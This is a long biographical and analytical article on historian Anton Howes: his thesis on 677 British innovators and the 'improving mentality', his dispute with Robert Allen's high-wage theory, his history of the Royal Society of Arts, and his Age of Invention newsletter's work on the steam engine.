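# Anton Howes: career and work of a historian of invention

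## Doctoral research at King's College London and the improving mentality, to 2019

Anton Howes is a British-based economic historian who studies invention, particularly why it accelerated in Britain between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. He received his doctorate from King's College London in 2016 and later became historian-in-residence at the Royal Society of Arts, a London society that has promoted improvements of every kind since 1754. Since 2019 he has written a newsletter called Age of Invention.

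Howes's work addresses an old question, why economic growth lasted in Britain. Some earlier societies, such as Song dynasty China and the Dutch Republic, also grew richer, but their growth eventually stopped. Britain's growth continued from the eighteenth century, and other countries followed. Historians call this shift to mechanised industry and sustained growth the Industrial Revolution, and they have attributed it to coal, colonies, canals, Protestantism, Parliament and patents, among other causes.

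Howes told Brown Political Review, in *BPR Interviews*, that before he turned to Britain he was curious about growth in general, and about puzzles like the Soviet Union, which kept improving its weapons and rockets but very little else. He credited *The Enlightened Economy*, by Joel Mokyr of Northwestern University, with turning him towards inventors. He did so in *What makes Joel Mokyr great* (2025), a tribute for the magazine Works in Progress, written when Mokyr won a share of the Nobel prize in economics that October.

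As Howes tells it there, Mokyr argued that growth came from ideas and from the way people organised useful knowledge. A natural philosopher might know that air has weight, and a glassworker might know how to make a long glass tube. Neither would get far alone, but together they could soon make a barometer. Eighteenth-century Britain's societies and publishing were unusually good at putting such people in touch. Mokyr also distinguished micro-inventions, the small gains that bigger markets and specialisation bring, from macro-inventions such as the Montgolfiers' hot air balloon, which nobody could have predicted from prices or resources. Howes kept the emphasis on ideas, but came to care less about what inventors knew and more about whether inventing occurred to them at all.

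Howes's early policy work was on schools. He had a first degree in war studies and history from King's and worked as a research consultant for the Centre for Market Reform of Education, where he co-wrote *School Vouchers for England* with its research director, Gabriel Heller Sahlgren. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Introduce school vouchers and liberalise free school creation to improve UK education*, Howes and Sahlgren proposed giving parents a voucher for any approved school, state or private. Lotteries would replace admission by distance at schools with too many applicants, and new schools would face less red tape. They expected a shortage of places by 2015. The institute, a classical liberal think tank, published the paper jointly with the centre and also made Howes a fellow. Its web page *Dr Anton Howes, Fellow* still listed him as one after 2020.

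### The thesis and its 677 innovators

*Anton Howes on The Causes of The Industrial Revolution* (Simon, 2013), a set of notes on a talk from December 2013, records an early version of his theory. Howes went through the standard explanations and found each too small. Enclosure of farmland accounted for about 1.5 per cent, canals and railways for about the same, and Britain could have imported its coal for around 1 per cent of GDP. He compared these figures with a 1,500 per cent rise in wealth. The notes date that rise to 1730–1820, which must be a slip, since a figure of that size fits the whole rise to modern incomes. This weakens the comparison, because a cause that is small relative to two centuries of growth may still account for a fair share of the growth in the first few decades.

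Howes proposed an "ideology of innovation", a subculture that took hold from about 1700, in place of the standard causes. At this stage his theory included Newtonian experiment, encyclopedias, better-drafted patents, Masonic lodges, religious dissenters, immigrants and a new taste for luxuries. His doctoral research narrowed it to fewer elements.

Howes told Miller (2021), in *History of Innovation*, that earlier lists of inventors were small and selective. As far as he could tell, nobody had gone systematically through as many as possible, so he compiled them in an enormous spreadsheet. His thesis, in political economy, covers 677 innovators active in Britain between 1651 and 1851. He chose 1851 because it was the year of the Great Exhibition in the Crystal Palace, when industrialisation was well under way, and then went back two hundred years. He counts as an innovator anyone on record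 as having introduced an improvement, or tried to, in any field. The list therefore includes James Watt and Richard Arkwright, but also Eleanor Coade, who manufactured artificial stone, and the advertising pioneer George Packwood, along with gardeners, surgeons and people who improved chimney-sweeping.

Howes counts innovators rather than innovations. In *The Coming UK Productivity Recovery*, a post on his blog Capitalism's Cradle, he explained that every so-called innovation is a bundle of smaller improvements, so a total that adds a flushing toilet to an iPhone is meaningless. On his measure, acceleration means that more people were improving things, in more trades and more places. He told Brown Political Review that inventors clustered in a few centres such as London in the sixteenth century and were much more dispersed by the eighteenth. In the blog post, he wrote that by the time his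 list reached 677 innovators, he was scraping the barrel for obscure names.

For each person he recorded what he could find about their training, work, acquaintances and conduct. Soon after defending the thesis he summarised the results in another post, *How Innovation Accelerated in Britain 1651-1851*. He reported that nearly all of the 677 began to innovate after meeting inventors, who might be teachers, employers, neighbours, relatives or friends. Over 80 per cent went on to spread innovation by publishing, lecturing, funding, advising or founding societies. About 40 per cent held patents, but they very rarely sued anyone for infringement or lobbied to extend their rights. Howes treats Watt, who did both, as an exception.

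### An idea that people catch

The argument Howes built on this has three steps, and the evidence for them is of quite different kinds.

He begins by denying that innovation comes naturally. Most explanations of the Industrial Revolution take it for granted that would-be inventors always existed and were waiting for secure property, or patents, or customers, or a bit of respect. In his essay *Is Innovation in Human Nature?* Howes answers that people mostly fail to innovate because it never crosses their minds. He had just been to a conference where the name tags kept flipping over on their lanyards. Everyone there wanted to be recognised and the cure took seconds, yet out of hundreds of people exactly one had written a name on both sides. (It wasn't Howes.)

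His favourite historical case is John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733. A weaver lifts every other lengthwise thread, the warp, and passes a shuttle trailing the crosswise thread, the weft, through the gap from one hand to the other. Kay put a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle and attached a string with a handle, the picker, to jerk it across at speed, which made weaving far faster. The parts were wood and string, and the design required no science. Wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages, and millions of skilled people had worked at looms for some five thousand years without making the change. Neither the law nor the market helped Kay. The device was technically illegal because it saved labour, competitors pirated the patent, and angry weavers drove him to France.

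This argument by elimination works well. If materials, knowledge and the wish for faster weaving had all been there for centuries, none of them can explain the date. It does much less to explain what did happen in 1733. Howes writes in the essay that earlier weavers never knew an innovator, but he names nobody who inspired Kay. Earlier attempts may also have failed and left no trace. Howes raised that possibility about inventions generally when he talked to the Charter Cities Institute, where he also conceded that the wood and string took some effort to work out.

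Replies to *Is Innovation in Human Nature* on the Progress Forum cited a modern survey in which only 6 per cent of British respondents had modified or invented a product in the previous three years, and 3.7 per cent in Japan. Innovating is therefore rare, but the figures don't show whether people have to learn it from someone, since a rare inborn temperament would produce the same result. Howes wrote in that thread that one of his hardest tasks in seminars is persuading economists that innovation might lie outside a person's set of choices altogether. Their resistance is understandable, because a model in which people weigh costs and benefits explains little about an option they have never noticed.

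The second step in Howes's argument is that people get the habit of improving from others. He calls this habit the improving mentality and insists that it is separate from any particular technique. Erasmus Darwin, a physician, improved carriages, and his friend Richard Lovell Edgeworth went on to improve farm machinery and telegraphs. If Darwin had passed on only technical knowledge, Edgeworth would be expected to have kept to carriages. Joseph Bramah, a young cabinet-maker, watched his employers improve toilets and then invented locks and a hydraulic press. Some of the people on the list seem to have been unable to stop improving things. The engineer William Fairbairn tried to improve romance, and the architect Robert Salmon designed a truss for his own hernia.

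Other societies also had outbreaks of invention. Howes argues, as his third step, that Britain's lasted because its innovators preached improvement to others. He compares them to a religion, which needs missionaries as well as believers, and reduces their creed to two commandments, to improve and to pass it on. George Stephenson, for example, gave train operators tips while waiting on the platform. Howes disagrees here with Deirdre McCloskey, the economic historian who argues that commerce and invention flourished once society granted them dignity. In her theory, as he put it to Brown Political Review, lifting a rock off the lawn lets the grass grow, whereas his inventors are weeds that come up anyway and eventually move the rock themselves.

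### The 2017 papers

After the doctorate, Howes became a postdoctoral research associate at the Political Theory Project at Brown University in Rhode Island. There he moved the starting point of his account, which had been 1651, back by a century. He reasoned that the people who founded the Royal Society, the scientific academy, in 1660 must already have formed a community, and letters from the time show that they had. An account starting in 1651 therefore began after the development it needed to explain. He told Brown Political Review that 1550 to 1650 was the crucial century, and described himself as a late convert to the idea.

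Two working papers, *The Spread of Improvement* (April 2017) and *The Relevance of Skills to Innovation during the British Industrial Revolution*, cover the longer period from the death of Henry VIII in 1547 to 1851. The abstract of the first, part of which Upcarta reproduces, defines the improving mentality as "a frame of mind" rather than a skill or special understanding, and traces its passage from person to person and across the country. Howes's list of inventors had over 1,000 people in March 2017, according to the podcast Economics Detective, and he later told the Charter Cities Institute that it had almost 1,500. The extra century explains some of that growth but probably not all of it, since Tudor England had fewer inventors, so there were evidently more to find than he had thought when the list stood at 677.

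Howes told Miller that 81 per cent of the innovators on the larger list had known another inventor before their own first known invention, slightly fewer than the "nearly all" of 2016. He applied a fairly strict standard for contact, which was often prolonged and might be with a relative, an employer, a close friend, a long-standing neighbour or the master in an apprenticeship. He also found tiny villages with surprisingly many inventors, sometimes because a single inventor had retired there. England was a technological backwater in the 1540s, and Howes thinks the improving mentality arrived from Italy, Germany and the Netherlands, partly with Protestant refugees.

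Howes found that at least a third of his innovators improved something in which they had no training or experience. For the Charter Cities Institute, he added that these innovators' fathers' trades were no help either. Henry Bessemer, who invented a steelmaking process, admitted knowing little about metallurgy and thought this was an advantage because he had nothing to unlearn.

That fits poorly with other research. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied 759 mechanics and engineers and found that most had trained through apprenticeship. Much of the difference must come from the samples, since Howes also included people such as gardeners and advertisers, who were less likely to have technical training. Even so, if a third of his innovators were untrained, up to two thirds had some relevant background. Howes's figure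 shows that outsiders could innovate, but not that skill made no difference to their chances of innovating or to whether their inventions worked when built.

### The quarrel with the high-wage theory

When Howes was writing, the main rival theory was Robert Allen's high-wage theory, set out in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). Allen argues that labour was expensive in Britain while coal and capital were cheap, so labour-saving machines became profitable there before anywhere else.

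Suppose a machine saves L days of work a year at a daily wage w, and costs C a year in fuel and capital. It is worth using when wL is greater than C. Britain had a high w and a low C, while China had the reverse. Somebody must also pay to develop the machine, and will do so only if the total gain from all the machines in use covers the development cost. The size of the market therefore matters as well as the wage.

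Howes's objection appears in an essay that the economist Brad DeLong excerpted in March 2017 for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Even a creative potter facing a high wage bill, he argues, might grumble and make do instead of inventing a labour-saving device. Expensive labour supplies a motive to invent, but the motive has no effect on someone who never thinks of inventing. He adds that invention picked up in every industry at about the same time, and that much of it saved energy or capital as readily as labour. Howes grants Allen that relative prices help to explain which inventions succeeded. The Lombe silk machinery, stolen from Piedmont, and the French Jacquard loom both did very well in high-wage Britain.

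That concedes more than it seems to, because Howes himself told Brown Political Review that a new technique in an industry making up half a per cent or one per cent of the economy hardly registers in GDP. National income rose because a few inventions took over large industries, above all cotton, and Howes accepts Allen's explanation for that stage. Better trusses and gardens are good evidence that a habit of mind was widespread, but weak evidence about where the growth came from.

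Allen's defenders can go further and argue that prices matter even before an invention exists, because developing a working machine costs money and backers want to know whether it will pay. An essay at The Roots of Progress imagines a grandee who turns down the steam engine because the empire has plenty of labour and the grandee owns many slaves. An improving mentality would achieve little in such a place. Critics of Allen often object that inventors seldom mention saving labour. The blogger Pseudoerasmus, generally a sceptic about Allen, defended him on this point in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution* (2016). A weaver who wants more yarn faster is in effect short of spinners, even if the patent application doesn't mention saving labour.

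The theory has been in more trouble over its wage data. Pseudoerasmus collects the main findings:

- Judy Stephenson found that the London building "wages" Allen relied on were fees to contractors, and that the workers got at least 20 to 30 per cent less. Allen had Paris wages at about 50 per cent of London's in 1750–1775. Taking a fifth off the London figure raises that to about 62 per cent.
- Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found hand spinners earning around four pence a day, where Allen had assumed more than eight. Their evidence is all British, with little from the Lancashire cotton trade, so it leaves the comparison with France open.
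- Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda pointed out that an employer cares about the cost of the work done. If an English spinner earned twice as much as a French one and spun twice as much, the yarn cost the same and the machine had no special appeal in England.

Allen has replied to Stephenson, and the argument over contractors' margins went on.

A later study, *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* by Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, compared English counties and attributed Britain's success largely to its supply of skilled artisans, especially metalworkers. According to the essay *The last crusade fighting for the holy land of industrialism*, the study found that the counties that industrialised had low wages and high skills, and that these two variables plus access to markets explain about 70 per cent of the regional variation in textile employment in 1831. This counts against Allen's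 argument, at least within Britain. It also gives Howes little support, because it makes skill central again. The finding is compatible with Howes's account if inventors could be amateurs but needed skilled people to build their machines.

Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, had judged both Allen's and Mokyr's accounts promising but short of evidence. One common way to reconcile them is to use Allen's to explain the demand for inventions and Mokyr's to explain the supply. Howes's work belongs on the supply side, and his argument about the breadth of invention is the part hardest to fit into Allen's account, because expensive labour might explain a spinning machine but it is hard to see how it would explain a hernia truss.

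### What a list of innovators can prove

The serious weakness in Howes's own evidence is that everyone in the sample innovated. He knows that 81 per cent of innovators had met an inventor, but to show that this made a difference he would need the same figure for similar people who never innovated. If only 5 per cent of comparable potters, clerks and engineers had met an inventor, the odds of prior contact were about eighty times higher among the innovators, which would be very strong evidence. If 60 per cent had, the ratio falls to just under three. The low figure is surely closer to the truth for the population at large, but the fair comparison is with people of the same trade, town and class, and in the Birmingham of the 1780s it might have been hard to avoid meeting inventors. Contact could also have brought money, introductions or technical training as well as the improving mentality.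 The outsiders on the list are evidence against technical training as the explanation, but they make up only a third of it.

The 80 per cent figure for sharing will tend to overstate how open inventors were, because it comes from a list built from surviving records. Inventors who published, lectured and joined societies left a paper trail for historians to find two centuries later, while those who kept a process secret often did not. The figure must partly reflect real openness, given how much public-spirited activity Howes documents, but nobody can say how much.

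Howes ended his 2016 summary by acknowledging another limit. He could not explain why Britain was unique by looking at Britain alone, and needed to compare its inventors with those of societies where invention failed to take off. He told Brown Political Review his hunch was that France had plenty of invention, but with less economic effect. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2024) have since compared British and French patents in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*. They found that British inventors worked more in technologies central to the innovation network, where an advance leads to further advances elsewhere. This fits Howes's hunch, but leaves open whether French inventors were slower to share or less likely to have picked up the improving mentality from a friend.

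None of this work has been through peer review at a journal. Examiners passed the thesis, and the rest came out as working papers, blog posts and interviews. Howes returned to King's as lecturer in economic history from about 2017 to 2019. His career page from the end of that period still listed the skills study as a working paper, along with syllabuses for two courses, "The World Economy and its History" and "Capitalism: For & Against". He told the Charter Cities Institute that he had tried journal publishing and found it stressful and largely pointless, because few people would read the result and some of the reviewers did not seem to be experts. He preferred books and a wider audience. In 2016 he had said that the thesis would soon become a book manuscript, which he was still writing in 2019.

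## The Royal Society of Arts and the book Arts and Minds, to 2020

Howes's first published book was *Arts and Minds* (2020), a history of the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), rather than the one based on his thesis. The RSA commissioned it, according to the critic Hitchings's Spectator review, *Science and philanthropy meet in the Royal Society of Arts* (2020). Howes was the society's historian-in-residence by 2019. On his home page from about that time, he describes the book as written and his two years of lecturing at King's as over, so he probably did much of the research while still teaching. The book seems to have been the main part of his job at the RSA, though he also wrote short pieces on the society's past for its website.

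The post gave him the use of the society's archive, which holds its minutes, correspondence and membership records, along with drawings and papers on inventions submitted for its prizes. New Books Network's *Anton Howes, "Arts and Minds"* calls his access "exclusive", which is probably too strong. Anyone can search the archive's catalogue, and the historian Yohann Guffroy, who reviewed the book, was using the society's records for his own doctorate. An outsider would have found it harder to interview Prince Philip, who became the society's president in the 1950s and spoke to Howes about its environmental work.

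### Shipley's plan of 1754

William Shipley, the Society's founder, was a landscape painter who said so little that customers at a London coffee house took him for a Jacobite spy. They reported him to a magistrate, suspecting that he was working to bring back the exiled Stuart kings. The broadcaster Matthew Sweet tells the story in *Sink or Swim*, his review of the book for History Today.

Shipley had already tried out a charitable fund in Northampton. Local gentry and merchants paid into it, and it bought fuel in summer, when prices were low, to sell to the poor in winter. The Dublin Society, founded in 1731, gave him the idea of using prizes. In March 1754 he and ten other men met in a London coffee house and combined the two ideas in a subscription fund that would offer prizes for improvements of any kind. An old account on the website Romantic London adds that the noblemen present promised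 to cover any shortfall at the end of the year. The first premiums, as the society called its advertised prizes, were for drawing, finding cobalt and growing madder. Cobalt and madder were used in pigments that British painters had to import.

Subscribers paid two guineas a year, a little over £2, and each had one vote on how to spend the money. Women could subscribe and vote too, which was very unusual. The society published problems, committees examined the entries, and the members decided who deserved a reward. As a rule they gave nothing for patented inventions. Howes told the Charter Cities Institute that the members thought a patented invention already had money behind it. The rewards went instead to people too poor to take out a patent or too grand to be seen in trade, and to inventions such as safer cranes that were useful but unlikely to make anyone rich.

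Howes attributes the society's success to its use of vanity. Earlier schemes in London had worked like venture capital, with backers taking a share of the patents, but they never attracted enough people. Shipley's subscribers got no share, but the society printed their names in a list alongside dukes and famous scientists. The furniture maker Thomas Chippendale could sit next to a duke at a meeting and possibly gain him as a customer. Adam Smith seems to have joined when he came to London to publicise *The Wealth of Nations*. Benjamin Franklin sent 20 guineas and later chaired the committee on colonies and trade (Bennett 2017, *Susan Bennett on the Society of Arts*).

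The society took a while to succeed. Shipley once waited two hours for a meeting that nobody came to. But it had 700 subscribers by 1758 and over 2,000 in the 1760s. Hitchings writes that the society was awarding £8,000 a year by 1764. Two thousand subscribers paying two guineas each would bring in only about £4,200, so that figure looks too high unless many gave much more or it covers several years.

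Howes found it hard to say what kind of organisation this was, and settled on a "subscription-funded national improvement agency". More recently, in *What is the RSA?*, he shortened this to "the nation's improvement agency". The word "agency" could mislead, because the society had no official powers. He also compares the society in its first hundred years to Kickstarter, except that subscribers pooled their money first and chose the projects afterwards. His description explains how the society could take up oak trees, chimney brushes and school examinations without changing its stated purpose. To explain why the members chose those things over others, Howes has to look at who the members were and who could win a vote. He found that some of them rigged the system to get prizes for themselves.

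### Trees and chimney brushes

Reviewing *Arts and Minds* for the French journal *Artefact*, Guffroy (2020) groups the book's thirteen chapters into three periods. The first runs from 1754 to 1851, when premiums were the society's main work. Howes presents the premiums partly as a contest with France, in which members wanted British artists to catch up with French ones and British industry to stay ahead.

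Fear of France also motivated the premiums for planting trees. A typical warship with 74 guns took about 3,000 trees to build, and Britain was importing more and more of its timber from the Baltic. If an enemy destroyed the fleet and blockaded the coast, Britain could not build a new fleet. But an oak needed 80 to 120 years to grow large enough, so nobody who planted one could expect to profit from it.

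One proposal was for parishes to plant the trees, since a parish outlasts any landowner. The profits would support the local poor, so anyone stealing wood would be stealing from their neighbours. The members decided to target landowners instead. Cash was unlikely to tempt a duke, so they offered medals each year to whoever planted the most trees, and the Duke of Beaufort won the first gold medal in 1758. The medals also gave the minor gentry a chance to have something in common with dukes. Howes later recounted the trees in Excel and found that the winners had planted at least 60 million, according to the RSA's *History fact a serious shortage of wood*. The usual figure, about a century old, was 50 million.

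The medals are a good example of status as an incentive, but the figure of 60 million trees is only a rough guide to their effect. Some of the winners would have planted trees anyway, and the count leaves out trees planted by people who competed and lost. An oak planted in 1758 would have been ready between 1838 and 1878, as the navy was changing from wood to iron, so the medals must have done more for the landscape than for the fleet. Britain went on losing its forests until the First World War, and Howes suggests only that it might have lost them faster without the medals.

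In 1802 the society offered a premium for a machine to sweep chimneys. Master sweeps were sending children, some only four years old, up the flues, and many died in accidents or of cancers caused by soot. George Smart, a timber merchant and engineer, soon won the premium with the "scandiscope", a brush that a sweep could work from the fireplace. It was cheap, weighed no more than a musket and could clean all but the most crooked flues.

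The master sweeps didn't want it. A separate campaigning society, whose members included William Wilberforce, led the effort to change their minds. According to the RSA's account of the premium, the campaigners subsidised the machines and paid prizes for using them, but some sweeps took the help and deliberately misused the brushes to put customers off. By 1809 the campaigners had given up on cooperation and were setting up new sweeps to compete with the old ones. Parliament banned climbing by boys under fourteen in 1834 and by anyone under twenty-one in 1840, but did not pass an enforceable law until 1875.

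That is 73 years after the premium. The invention was necessary, because a ban was hard to argue for while there was no other way to clean a flue. But Smart thought of the brush almost at once, and children went on climbing chimneys for two more generations because their employers preferred it. The case is a useful corrective to Howes's emphasis on whether people think of inventing at all.

### Henry Cole and the Great Exhibition

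Howes gives several reasons why the society was nearly bankrupt by the 1840s. Members interested in chemistry, for example, had left to found their own society, where they could listen to lectures instead of sitting on committees judging other people's inventions. Nobody wanted to vote for a higher subscription, so it stayed at two guineas and lost some of its cachet. From the 1820s the society had also filled up with engineers, manufacturers and patent agents, who used the patent system themselves and had less reason to care about prizes for unpatented work.

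The secretary, Francis Whishaw, looked to France for a remedy. The French state had held exhibitions of national industry since 1798. Manufacturers could see what their rivals were making, and customers could see what to ask for. The government, which had few statistics, could see which industries were behind. Whishaw planned a national exhibition for Britain but couldn't make it happen. Henry Cole, a civil servant and an ambitious member of the society, expanded the plan into the Great Exhibition of 1851, with exhibits from all over the world.

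In *Anton Howes on innovation history, the improving mindset, and progress studies* (Yeoh, 2021), Howes says the exhibition was partly meant to expose British shortcomings, which reformers could then use to press for changes in policy. On his account, Cole persuaded Prince Albert, the society's president, that an exhibition was the surest way to avoid a revolution like those of 1848. The organisers used no tax money. They borrowed against promised subscriptions, and the profit was large enough to buy the land in South Kensington where the Victoria and Albert Museum now stands. The society's share of the credit is debatable. It held the smaller exhibitions that came first and gave Cole a platform and a connection to Albert, but a royal commission oversaw the event.

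The previous official history, by Derek Hudson and Kenneth Luckhurst, treated the exhibition as the society's turning point. Howes instead treats Cole as the turning point. Until then the members had made decisions together, but Cole used the society to get what he wanted. When the engineers complained that the society was abandoning invention, Cole resigned from its council to bring about new elections, and won them.

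Cole was a utilitarian, who judged policies by whether they brought the greatest happiness to the greatest number. His own version was the greatest beauty for the greatest number, which Howes used as a chapter title. He campaigned for copyright in paintings and photographs, which Parliament granted in 1862. He also tried to provide public toilets at the time of the exhibition. Guffroy notes that the attempt failed so badly that the government concluded nobody wanted public toilets, which delayed their introduction for years.

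Cole's most lasting work with the society was in examinations. The churches ran most schools, and each would have fought a state system that taught another's religion, or none. The utilitarians saw that the state didn't need to run the schools if it controlled the exams and paid teachers by results. From the 1850s the society examined working men who studied at mechanics' institutes, the evening colleges that workers ran for themselves. It also tried out exams in new subjects, and Cole's government department took over those that attracted enough candidates. The society's examining board is now part of OCR, one of England's exam boards, and the R in the name refers to it.

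### Looking for a purpose after 1900

Howes argues that the society had no long-term vision between about 1910 and 1980. It still ran its exams, and it bought a Buckinghamshire village to save the old cottages, but managers and accountants were replacing the engineers and artists. It became "Royal" in 1908 and started calling its members fellows in 1914. Howes thinks becoming "Royal" was a mistake. He also thinks the term "fellow" is misleading, because people assume that a fellow has achieved something when anyone can pay to join.

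The environment is his main exception. In 1945 a manager at a pesticide firm arranged for the firm to give the society lectures on farming and weedkillers. Less than twenty years later Prince Philip read *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on the harm pesticides do, and sent it to every government minister. He had also noticed at a wildlife exhibition that the conservation groups didn't know one another. The society brought them together at a series of conferences called "The Countryside in 1970". Howes believes these helped turn scattered lovers of birds and wetlands into an environmental movement, but admits this is difficult to prove. The United States passed its main environmental laws in the decade after *Silent Spring*, so much of this movement would probably have developed without the society.

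In 1987 the society gave up its exam board, and with it a large part of its income, to concentrate on design, education and the environment. Econlib's *Self Interest, Public Good and the Royal Society of Arts* describes the whole modern period as a decline, from paying inventors to solve problems to giving medals to famous people. Howes is more forgiving. He told the Charter Cities Institute that the society kept having to find new things to do because its old projects had succeeded and become independent. That is a fair account of the exhibitions and the chemists, but it hardly justifies giving medals to famous people.

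Howes describes today's RSA as a social movement in search of a cause. It has about 30,000 fellows, who he thinks could be a formidable pressure group if they were given a purpose. Subscribers ran the society in 1754, but the chief executive runs it now, in a job that grew out of that of the secretary who took the minutes. Howes would like fellows with a project to behave more like Cole and push the organisation into taking it on. He would also like a new Great Exhibition, whoever runs it, with everything from powered lifting suits to the latest textile machines.

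### The reviews, and writing from the inside

Guffroy most liked that Howes had written a history "outside the walls". The two earlier general histories followed the society's internal development, while Howes examines its role in English society as a place where people promoted an idea of the public good, prepared reforms and argued. He also covers the later twentieth century, which no earlier general history had done. The drawback, Guffroy adds, is that readers who want to know how the society worked internally must go back to the older books.

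Guffroy complains that Howes often uses the word "patriotic" in the early chapters without making clear whether this is Howes's own judgement or the language of the time. He also objects that the last chapter poses a question, "Building a Social Movement?", instead of reaching a conclusion, and that the illustrations are only decoration, with no analysis of the images or the people who made them. Guffroy was writing a thesis on technical drawing, so he was likely to notice the lack of analysis, but the omission matters because the Society spent decades rewarding drawings.

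He also found very few women in the story before the 1980s. Women could join from the start, but Howes says it is difficult to know what part they played, and Guffroy points to Marina Giardinetti's research on the question. Econlib praises the early society for admitting women at all. This is compatible with Howes's account, since women's right to vote at meetings doesn't show how many attended. In the ten years after 1998, when Penny Egan became the first woman to direct the RSA, women's share of the membership rose from 5 to 30 per cent.

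Hitchings called the book "lucid and scrupulously researched" but thought its careful coverage of committees and funding risked being dry. He felt it was saved by odd details, such as the nine-year-old John Everett Millais coming up for a drawing prize and being too short for the president to see him over the desk. Sweet had hoped for an argument about where public spirit comes from and why it shifts as it does, but found a history of national shortages, of pigment, oak and cottages, and of the society's attempts to remedy them. Publicity for the paperback edition of *Arts and Minds* (2023) quotes Theodore Koditschek in the Journal of Modern History calling it an "original and important contribution", though publishers naturally choose favourable quotes. In *Anton Howes. Arts and Minds* (2021), her review for the Journal of British Studies, Susan Bennett called the book well researched. She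 belongs to a group devoted to the RSA's history, so she was well placed to catch mistakes but was not quite an outsider.

The RSA's earlier histories were not very independent. Its secretary wrote the first, in 1913, and another secretary co-wrote the second. Matthew Taylor, the RSA's chief executive while Howes was working on *Arts and Minds*, complained on the RSA's blog in 2009 about the second history's self-congratulatory tone.

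One chapter of Arts and Minds is called "Society of Snobs". In Howes's account, Cole lies to keep the society's Albert Medal from Michael Faraday, gets it for the Emperor Napoleon III, and later awards one to himself. Sweet looked for signs of deference and found none in the book's treatment of the past. He admired Howes for leaving the society's future open, but thought he was keen to make a hero of his boss, Taylor, as a moderniser who was shocked to find a regional annual meeting run as a 1950s dinner dance.

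So Howes could criticise the Victorians freely, but he was more careful about Taylor, the chief executive. In 2021, just after Taylor left, Howes told the Charter Cities Institute that the RSA was missing an opportunity by doing so little with its fellows. Howes, who was still the RSA's historian-in-residence, said this criticism applied to both the last chief executive and the next.

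## Age of Invention, The Entrepreneurs Network and Works in Progress, from 2019

Howes launched his newsletter, Age of Invention, in 2019, after he had left King's for the RSA. By January 2020 it was coming out weekly, and *The Age of Invention* (2020), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, recommended subscribing. The blogger had learned from the newsletter that a cricket pitch is as long as a surveyor's chain of the 1620s. In another issue, Howes explained that Parliament passed the Bubble Act of 1720, which restricted new companies, before the South Sea Company's crash rather than in response to it.

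By May 2021, when Howes spoke to Yeoh, the newsletter had won an award from Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. Anyone can read it free, and some readers pay. It had over 12,200 subscribers on 14 October 2022, according to the header of *Why wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?*, Part III (Howes, 2022). Headers collected in Reletter's *Age of Invention, by Anton Howes* give figures of over 40,000 around April 2025 and over 42,000 that July. These totals seem to include free readers, so they are weak evidence of his income, but late in 2025 the newsletter ranked 34th among paid history newsletters on Substack.

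By then Howes had published 143 issues, about one a fortnight over six years. The latest had come out one to three months apart, partly because of the amount of research each issue takes. The readership had more than tripled in under three years even though he was no longer writing every week.

### Why nobody invented the steam engine earlier

In 2022 Howes apologised to readers for a long silence. He had been translating sources from sixteenth-century French, Italian, Dutch, German and Latin, and they had made him doubt the usual history of the steam engine, which he had told several times himself. The steam engine mattered to his wider theory because it is the standard example of an invention that needed science, whereas he could argue that the flying shuttle needed none.

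He set out the usual history in Part I of *Why Wasn't the Steam Engine Invented Earlier?*. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli, a follower of Galileo, showed that the atmosphere has weight. Otto von Guericke then pumped the air from under a piston, so that the atmosphere pressed it down and lifted over a tonne. Denis Papin found that condensing steam also produced a partial vacuum. Thomas Newcomen, who may have read Papin, built a practical engine that he made public in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere, not the steam, pushed the piston down.

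Thomas Savery fits awkwardly into this sequence because the engine he patented in 1698 had no piston. Steam filled a vessel, cold water poured over the vessel condensed it, and the partial vacuum sucked water up a pipe. Fresh steam then pushed the water higher. Savery's engine couldn't drain deep mines, but it was cheap, and people used it for fountains, saltworks and waterwheels for most of a century.

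Howes was surprised by a 1615 book by the French engineer Salomon de Caus, which described a fountain with copper vessels partly full of water. By day the sun heated the vessels, which forced water out through the fountain. At night the vessels cooled and drew more water up from a cistern. De Caus was using atmospheric pressure almost thirty years before Torricelli, though he explained the effect by nature's horror of a vacuum. He also gave a recipe for a cement to fix glass lenses to the copper, which Howes takes as a strong sign that de Caus built at least one of these fountains.

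Howes told the longer story in a later essay with animated diagrams, *The origins of the steam engine*, sponsored by Jason Crawford's organisation, The Roots of Progress. In the third century BC, Philo of Byzantium described how air pushes when heated and sucks when cooled. By 1606 the Spanish engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz had a steam pump for mines that worked by pushing alone. In the late 1630s the gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff tried raising water by suction on a large scale at Vauxhall, near London. Nobody has found the full details of his device, but a French Jesuit published what looks like the same one in 1653, and it worked by condensing steam. If Howes is right about Kalthoff, the pushing and suction methods that Savery's engine combined both existed about sixty years before his patent.

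Howes also reverses part of the usual order by tracing some of the science to a practical problem. Practical people noticed that suction would not raise water above about 34 feet, and one of them, Giovanni Battista Baliani, wrote to Galileo in 1630 about a siphon that did not work. That puzzle led to Torricelli's experiment. In his Progress Forum comments, Howes said he was asking whether a useful engine had to wait for the particular discoveries of Torricelli and his successors, not calling science unimportant.

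Crawford doubted that the early devices counted. He had argued at The Roots of Progress that a machine too weak or expensive for real use might as well not exist, and he cited an estimate that James Watt's engine had 250,000 times the torque of Hero of Alexandria's steam-driven ball. He added that Newcomen's engine produced motion, which could eventually drive anything. Howes replied that the ball was probably used to demonstrate a point in a debate about what causes wind. He also said that Newcomen's engine, like Savery's, mostly pumped water, and that only Watt's could drive almost every kind of machinery.

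Howes has the stronger argument about Savery, whose engines did useful work for decades. Crawford's objection is more convincing in the case of de Caus, whom Howes at first credited with a "solar-powered steam engine". In the later essay he describes the same fountain as running on heated air. Air that cools from 50°C to 15°C in a closed vessel loses about 11 per cent of its pressure, enough to raise water by roughly a metre, while condensing steam leaves a near-vacuum and can raise water nearly ten metres. The fountain also completed only one stroke a day.

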